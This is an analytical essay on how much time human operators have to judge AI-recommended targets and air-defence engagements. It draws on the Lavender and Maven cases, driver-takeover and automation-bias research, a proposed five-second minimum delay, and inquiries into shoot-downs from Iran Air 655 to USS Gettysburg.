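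However, Defense One notes that US forces had shown they could handle the current volume of attacks, though they relied increasingly on expensive missiles. Gainey considered bringing in more sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy. The formula supports this view, since each extra kilometre of warning adds 20 seconds against a drone flying at 50 metres a second, though only about one second against a missile at 900. Microphones like those Ukraine uses, placed to pick up the drone 100 km away instead of 10, would add half an hour, enough for several crews to divide forty drones among themselves.

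The need to automate is therefore weaker for slow drones than for fast missiles. If a force detects drones late and has one operator for forty of them, that operator has four seconds for each. Nobody can change that during the attack, but planners could have changed it months earlier by buying sensors and training more people.

### Deadlines that commanders set

All these examples involve a defender who suffers if nobody acts in time. When a force is choosing what to attack, the time pressure depends on what would happen if the person deciding took another ten minutes. A missile launcher that is about to fire may fire or drive away in that time, but a headquarters building will still be there. The delay would mean fewer strikes that day, which may matter to the commander, but nothing about the building requires a faster decision.

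The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely their data matched that of known militants. The data included photographs, phone records and social connections. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew that about 10 percent of its results were errors.

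One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. In a fuller version of the quotation, from a Guardian report that Ednews republished, the officer described doing dozens of these checks a day with "zero added-value as a human" and said that it saved a lot of time. The check can catch a woman whom the program has marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, the list contained about 3,700 errors.

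According to the officers, the army usually attacked these people at home, often at night. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a target had come home. His arrival set a deadline for the strike, but an analyst could have decided the day before whether he was a militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of twenty. Ten minutes might still be too short for a decision to kill someone, but the army could have allowed far more than 20 seconds by assigning more analysts or accepting fewer targets.

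Abraham quotes a 2021 book that proposes removing this delay with a machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He identifies the book's author as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Its statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), denies that the military uses artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

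These accounts conflict more over what Lavender was than over how long people spent reviewing its targets. The military's statement describes what its directives require but gives no figure for the time analysts took. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's description of their own routine, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides partly consistent and raises the question of what checking took place after the software had produced a name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second approval is therefore a serious allegation rather than an established average.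 It has some support from a different officer, who told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation reports.

### Maven in the Iran war

The main American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports, marks possible targets, and suggests which weapon to use on each. It does not fire weapons. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give the system permanent funding, and by September it had more than 100,000 users, according to an official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

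The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by an Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The director of a US intelligence agency said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which cites another outlet.

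None of these figures shows how long anyone took to approve a strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at the same time, and planners can prepare the targets for the opening day of a war well beforehand. If twenty reviewers checked all of a thousand recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each, but nobody has published how many they did review. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven produces targets faster than people used to, but there is no public equivalent of the 20-second claim.

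Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, nonetheless told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News organisations, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November, so the role of time pressure is unknown. But because the school was a fixed site, whoever put it on the target list could have checked its current use before the attack began.

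More time would not have been enough if nobody questioned the information. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. The number of US strikes in which Maven helped remains classified, so this finding doesn't establish what caused the harm.

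### Does the faster side win?

Supporters of faster targeting argue that a slower force loses. Military planners often describe fighting as a cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. ARI sets out this argument and accepts that the advantage is real. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, goes further and claims that a system that destroys a target seconds after detecting it, rather than hours, makes an adversary obsolete.

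Watts finds a similar argument in British policy, that Britain will have to build more autonomous weapons if its adversaries do. He warns that this assumption can reinforce itself, because when one country speeds up in the belief that its rival will, the rival has a reason to speed up too.

The tempo argument is strongest when each side's action directly limits the other's time. An operator who insists on taking 20 seconds to respond to the 900-metre-a-second missile in the example loses the ship. ARI would exempt time-critical defences from the minimum decision time it proposes for autonomous attacks. The same reasoning applies to a mobile launcher preparing to fire, though a commander there has more options than a ship's crew and may be able to keep watching the launcher or warn the people it threatens.

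For many other attacks, human approval takes little time compared with what software saves. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom ARI quotes, points out that a person only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon, which may take little extra time. Suppose finding a target and preparing an attack took four hours, and software reduces this to ten seconds. With a ten-minute human review added, the process is still more than twenty times faster than before. Removing the review would save another ten minutes, which matters only if something important can change in that time.

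Faster software can even give people more time. According to the Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations, credited AI with cutting the time needed to send threat information to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a threat 20 minutes earlier has longer to decide what to do. In the missile formula, this means a smaller *ts*. The operator gains every second the equipment saves, unless a commander uses that time to handle more targets.

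The tempo argument is stronger when applied to a whole campaign. Even if no single building is urgent, hitting a thousand in one day can stop an enemy from moving equipment, replacing commanders or striking back. This military advantage explains why commanders want more targets, but it does not require short reviews. A country that chooses when to start a campaign can check fixed targets in advance, and more reviewers can work in parallel once it begins.

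The Iran war does not prove either side right, because it doesn't show how a slower campaign would have gone. Cooper said that the campaign achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. Feldstein argues that leaders confused speed and scale with victory, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. But in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The military therefore had months in which it could have spent longer on each target on that list, at least the fixed ones.

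## What a person can do in a few seconds

In the ship example, a fast missile leaves the crew ten seconds before they must launch. The operator cannot spend all ten on the decision. He or she first has to notice that something has appeared, understand what it is and predict what it will do next, and after deciding has to press a key or give an order.

Psychologists call the first three steps situation awareness. They usually follow the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divides it into perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means, and projection of how the situation will develop. Suppose a new track appears on a radar operator's screen. The operator perceives its height, speed and identification signal, comprehends that these fit an airliner that has just taken off, and projects that it will keep climbing and pass overhead. Each step builds on the one before, according to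 *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. An operator who misreads the height will probably also misjudge what the aircraft is and what it will do next.

There is little research on how long these steps take a weapon crew, as ARI acknowledges. Most of the timing evidence comes from people in cars.

### Drivers who take back control

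Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. The driver may have been reading or playing a game, and must quickly work out what is happening. A person supervising an automated weapon can face a similar task.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. Across 520 cases in the literature, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a deadline based on the average would give them too little time. People can also take much longer when nothing is urgent. In those conditions, Eriksson and Stanton recorded takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to EE World.

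Takeover time ends at a driver's first deliberate movement, which may come well before the driver understands the situation. Researchers usually define that movement as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. A startled driver can brake within a second without knowing what is ahead, and a weapon operator can press a key just as fast.

Other experiments tested understanding more directly by recording whether drivers looked for dangers that had not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared simulator drivers who got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard with drivers who had been in control throughout. Those in control throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than the 4-second group.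 Drivers who got control back needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had never given it up.

In another simulator experiment, fifty people played a game on a tablet until the car warned them to take over. Those with four seconds' warning looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47 percent. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

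In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less time reacted sooner, but they handled the car more violently and took over control less well. A hurried operator's fast response is therefore poor evidence that they have understood the situation.

Researchers have recommended warning drivers between 5 and 15 seconds before they must take over from an automated system. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a margin of 6 seconds, nearly 9 seconds in total, from the studies that gave enough detail. They argue against any fixed figure because the time a driver needs varies with the person and the situation. They also warn that drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore it.

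It is hard to say how far these numbers apply to a weapon crew. A trained operator on watch is usually looking at the screen already, so should notice a new track sooner than a driver who is playing a game. But the operator has to infer from symbols who is in a distant aircraft and what they intend, while the driver sees a familiar kind of scene through the windscreen. The driving figures may therefore overstate how long a crew takes to notice something and understate how long it takes to understand it. For a crew, the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that understanding takes several seconds longer than reacting.

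### When a machine offers the answer

An operator who cannot finish all the steps in time can skip some by trusting a machine that has already identified the target. This is often sensible, since the machine may be more accurate than a hurried person. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

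Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied the problem in the planning of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes. While working on the controls for a new version of the missile, she tested a simple decision aid and found a potential for automation bias. She concluded that designers need to identify which tasks to leave to people as well as which to automate. She also argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that it may become unclear who is responsible for a decision that an operator made on a machine's advice.

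In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on an automated decision aid. Participants matched missiles to missions. Under time pressure they used the aid significantly more often, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem, so it isn't clear that they let the aid solve it for them. Their situation also differed from a missile-defence operator's, because they requested the program's help, while the operator gets a recommendation without asking for one.

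*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

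People who knew very little about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate rose to 25 percent among those who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but do not know its limits. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

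Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. But those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from having less time.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague at the US Military Academy repeated the experiment with 236 cadets, most of whom will become Army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

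The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice compared with 9.0 percent. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training, but the description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

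This is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education may explain it, but they cannot prove this. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds with no time limit, they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

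The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But this figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, because the number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start and kept their answer.

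The experiment also leaves out much of what a serving crew faces. Nobody's life depended on the answer, and each cadet judged one aircraft at a time for about 12 minutes in total. The cadets always made their own identification before they saw the advice. An operator who sees the machine's recommendation first has no earlier answer to compare it with, and may find it harder to disagree. Kahn and colleagues note that they could measure only errors of commission. They could not test whether people fail to step in when a machine gives no warning, which is the error that matters most for someone supervising an automatic weapon.

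More time does not always prevent automation bias. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then had unlimited time to answer again and choose whether to fire a missile.

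When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of cases, but after a disagreement their answers were right in only 53.8 percent. Participants who changed their answer were no more confident in the new one than they had been in the first.

The researchers designed the task to make people unsure, not to model military procedure, so the 58.3 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a real crew would defer to advice. Unlimited time did not help, because the mark had disappeared and participants had nothing left to check. In the aircraft experiment, people could compare the advice with the picture, and they changed their minds much less often. An operator needs both time to check a recommendation and independent evidence to check it against.

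### Watching a machine that is usually right

Unlike a survey participant, who knows that a decision is coming, the supervisor of an automatic weapon may watch for months without needing to step in. People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers follow a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. If a missile-defence operator's attention has drifted in the same way, some of the ten seconds will pass before he or she notices anything.

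A more reliable machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system make a thousand correct identifications has good reason to expect the next to be correct too. Total errors may still fall because the machine makes fewer, but the operator becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

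People also lose the ability to do a task that a machine normally does for them. In two laboratory experiments on supervisory control, participants performed better and felt less strain with automated help, but those who had used the most automated of three aids had trouble when they had to do the task by hand again. Participants showed complacency with all three aids.

Training helps with some of this, but it has limits, partly because an operator who steps in only when the machine fails gets little practice at the hardest part of the job. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how cockpit design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. Hawley, the Patriot specialist, writes in his paper for the think tank CNAS that the role automation leaves to people is hard to prepare for and hard to perform, and he expects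 the lessons of older systems to apply to newer ones.

### Why a veto is weaker than an approval

At level 3 of Noel Sharkey's scale of supervision, a person must approve each attack, so hesitation prevents it. At level 4 the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, so hesitation lets it go ahead. Patriot's two modes differ in the same way.

| Sharkey's level | What the person has to do in the time available | If the person does nothing |
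|---|---|---|
| 1. Person selects the target | Notice, understand, predict, decide and act | No attack |
| 2. Person chooses from a program's suggestions | Compare the suggestions, and consider whether all are wrong | No attack |
| 3. Person approves the program's choice | Check one suggestion and approve it | No attack |
| 4. Person can veto the program's choice | Notice the choice, find a reason to object and stop the attack | Attack |
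| 5. No person takes part | Nothing | Attack |

In Sharkey's description of level 4, the person has only a restricted time to veto. Suppose an operator finishes judging a target before the deadline 40 percent of the time, is right in 90 percent of those cases, and does nothing if time runs out.

| | Weapon needs approval | Weapon fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: chance of an attack | 4% | 64% |
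| Real threat: chance of no attack | 64% | 4% |

If the operator must approve each attack, the weapon attacks a wrong target only when the operator finishes in time (a 40 percent chance) and makes a mistake (a 10 percent chance), so the probability is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent. If the operator can only veto, the weapon attacks a wrong target unless the operator finishes in time and is right, so the probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or 64 percent. The 60-percentage-point difference is the chance that the operator runs out of time. If the operator always finished, approval and veto would give the same results, so the choice between them matters most when time is short.

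Navies want the veto because, if the system needed approval to fire, the crew in this example would fail to shoot at 64 percent of real missiles (second row of the table). In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Commander Christi Montgomery of the US Navy imagines such a case. A destroyer in the South China Sea has set its Aegis system to require an operator's permission, because firing by accident in peacetime could start a war. The crew sounds the alarm with less than five seconds left, and supersonic missiles sink the ship. Montgomery argues that policymakers have relied on outdated assumptions about how much time there is, and have taken for granted that human judgement is better than the machine's.

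Montgomery is right that requiring approval can lead to deaths, though one invented attack cannot show how often this would happen. Whether the requirement is still justified depends on what else could be in the sky, since a 64 percent chance of attacking the wrong target matters far more near an air route than over empty sea. IHL also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to assume that he or she is, whereas a level 4 weapon attacks if the operator is still unsure when time runs out.

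Approval has an advantage over a veto only if operators withhold it when they have not finished checking, and they may not. If they approve anyway because the machine is usually right, the chance of attacking the wrong target rises to 64 percent, the same as with a veto, even though the weapon would still be formally classified at level 3.

### A minimum of five seconds

To prevent this, ARI proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, though it does not want to ban autonomy. The group objects that current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what counts as judgment, so an operator can comply by approving a recommendation after a glance.

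The main evidence is research on drivers, from which ARI reports that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, that awareness keeps improving up to about seven seconds, and that extra time helps less after that. Five seconds is the middle of this range. As evidence that longer delays are harmful, ARI cites research on combat identification in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

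The rule would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft, unless the attack is time-critical. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons, or require more time where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. It would not cover weapons that intercept incoming munitions, such as vehicle protection systems and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar bombs, because physics limits the time they have to respond. The sinking of Montgomery's destroyer is therefore not an argument against the rule.

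The driving studies support some minimum, but five seconds looks too low. Drivers given four seconds' warning looked at 29 percent of hidden hazards, and those given six looked at 47 percent. If the share rises steadily in between, five seconds would give about 38 percent. Drivers needed eight seconds to do as well as if they had never given up control, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers' awareness was still low with seven. The combat research doesn't justify stopping at five either, because it concerns information that arrives ten seconds late, not an operator who spends ten seconds looking at a live picture. ARI reasonably presents five seconds as a minimum that others can raise, but organisations under pressure often treat a minimum as the normal amount.

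A delay also does not by itself make people think. The Israeli officer who described approving Lavender's targets spent about 20 seconds on each, four times the proposed minimum, and checked only that the target was male. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time. The rule could simply slow down automatic approval. ARI accepts that interfaces, training and experience matter too, but argues that none of them can help an operator who has no time to think. That is correct, but it makes the five seconds only one of the conditions necessary for judgement.

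The wording leaves two gaps. It requires time to pass but doesn't say that a person must approve the attack, so a weapon that waits five seconds for a veto and then fires might comply. It also counts the time from each recommendation, so if ten arrive together, the same five seconds cover all of them and the operator has half a second for each. Lawmakers could close both gaps by requiring an approval and at least five seconds of one person's attention for each target. Even this rule would slow a large campaign very little. One operator could approve 720 targets an hour, and two could get through the 1,000 recommendations an hour that a US official attributed to Maven.

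The most common objection to a minimum delay is that an opponent may not impose one on its own weapons. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. The size of the disadvantage depends on the target. A fast attack boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds, which would rarely change the outcome if the boat is still several kilometres away. The delay could decide the outcome if two forces are already within range and about to fire, but commanders would presumably class that situation as time-critical and waive the rule.

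The waiver deals with the objection but weakens the rule. A commander can describe almost any moving target as time-critical, and in wartime there will nearly always be an operational reason to go faster. The US Army's instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode lasted only until the 1991 Gulf War, and a five-second rule would come under the same pressure. The rule would be more likely to last if commanders had to record each waiver and explain it afterwards, which would take none of the operator's time during the engagement.

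## Air-defence accidents in which people had seconds or minutes

ARI supports its five-second minimum with a 2003 accident in which an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. Crews made similar mistakes in four other shoot-downs, in 1988, 2003, 2020 and 2024. The five shoot-downs killed 469 people, all but three of them in two airliners. Inquiries and military commanders have described what the crews saw and, in some cases, how long they had to decide. The reported times range from about ten seconds to four minutes.

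### Iran Air 655, July 1988

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for an hour, but the captain had decided not to fire. The US Navy then gave its captains in the Persian Gulf much more freedom to shoot.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reconstruct the next few minutes, partly from the Pentagon's investigation. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming straight at them at about 450 knots and assumed that it was joining the battle. They sent warnings on military and civilian channels and treated the lack of a reply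 as a further sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. At 10:51 the crew decided to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

The operators had told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The mistake seems to have come from a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first labelled it 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using. The number 4474 passed to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Rogers did not know this, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. A senior air-defence officer could have caught the error by checking the altitude, but did not.

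The Pentagon's investigators wrote that the compression of time had given the captain of the Vincennes "an extremely short decision window". The crew of the Sides had the same few minutes and received the same radar data through a data link. Their captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. Four minutes was therefore enough for the crew of the Sides, though they were not fighting gunboats at the time. A slightly later launch might have saved the airliner if the Sides had passed on what its specialists had just learned. The crew of the Vincennes already had time to check the aircraft's altitude, which would have taken a few seconds.

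Aegis has a long-range radar partly to give crews more time for such judgements. The Vincennes lost that benefit by operating close to an airfield. Its crew was also the first to take an Aegis cruiser into combat, and the investigators thought stress had probably contributed significantly to the accident. Afterwards, the Navy carried out seven years of research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays.

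### The RAF Tornado, March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the Patriot accident. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on the screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men on board.

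ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and hitting it. The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Both figures could be true only if the crew used very little of that minute, and even then the ten-second figure is hard to reconcile with the aircraft's height. At 18,000 feet, the Tornado was at least 5.5 km from the launcher. An interceptor flying at 1,500 metres a second would need nearly four seconds to cover that distance, which leaves about six seconds for the crew and the system to detect the aircraft, classify it, request identification and launch.

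The board's figure is much better supported than ARI's. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, whereas ARI gives no source for its number. A minute is twelve times the minimum that ARI proposes, but that minimum would probably not have applied, because the crew believed they were intercepting an incoming munition.

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have seemed dangerous to anyone who believed the symbol on the screen.

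Several earlier decisions had left the crew with little reason to doubt it:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it.
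- The battery could request an encrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.
- The pilot followed the published route home. The board thought the route might have been different if its planners had considered where the Patriots were.

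US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

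After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they therefore left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April. The tactical director, an officer in the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and locked on to a nearby F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

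Central Command's summary gives a different account, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In it, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and an air-defence headquarters repeated the mistake. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, another news report on the same inquiry, mentions two batteries and says that soldiers violated launch procedures, though the summary did not explain how. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley calls an example of hindsight bias.

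It isn't clear how many seconds anyone had. The standby arrangement should have made the time available less important, because it allowed commanders to hold fire for as long as they liked. In effect, a launch now needed approval, where before it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and the director gave that approval by accident. A few extra seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to realise that the order would cause a launch.

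The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. By then there were no more missiles to intercept, so crews never had to defend against one under the stricter rule.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020

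On 8 January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range missile system carried on a vehicle, shot down a Boeing 737 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops.

Bode and Watts draw on the account that General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards gave three days later. Iran's air defences were on their highest alert, and the network had warned crews several times that cruise missiles were coming. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get permission to fire, but either jamming or heavy network traffic kept him from reaching his superiors. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data, and he fired. Hajizadeh accepted that the airliner had been flying normally.

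The ten-second figure needs some caution because it comes from the force that fired the missiles. The deadline makes more sense if the operator believed he was facing a cruise missile, since one flying at 250 metres a second and first noticed 2.5 km away would arrive in ten seconds. The airliner's speed does not explain the deadline, because an aircraft flying at 140 metres a second as it climbed would have covered only 1.4 km in that time.

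Another minute could have changed the outcome by letting the operator reach his superiors or consider the aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian air corridor. But he probably lacked a reliable picture of other traffic, because crews often operate the Tor-M1 without connecting it to the national radar network.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, the operator, rather than the software, misclassified the airliner.

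### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The most recent case happened in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships with missiles and drones. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* report the findings of the Navy's 152-page investigation.

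| Time on 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier group launches strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the network that shares data between ships and aircraft, stops working |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond earlier than expected, and commanders reassign more jets to defend the ships |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | Observers on the Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have landed |
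| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning F/A-18s |
| Almost five minutes after the first report of firing | The battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two men in the jet saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew also considered ejecting, but the missile fired at them passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

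The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly for weeks, but the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled an enemy missile, and then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

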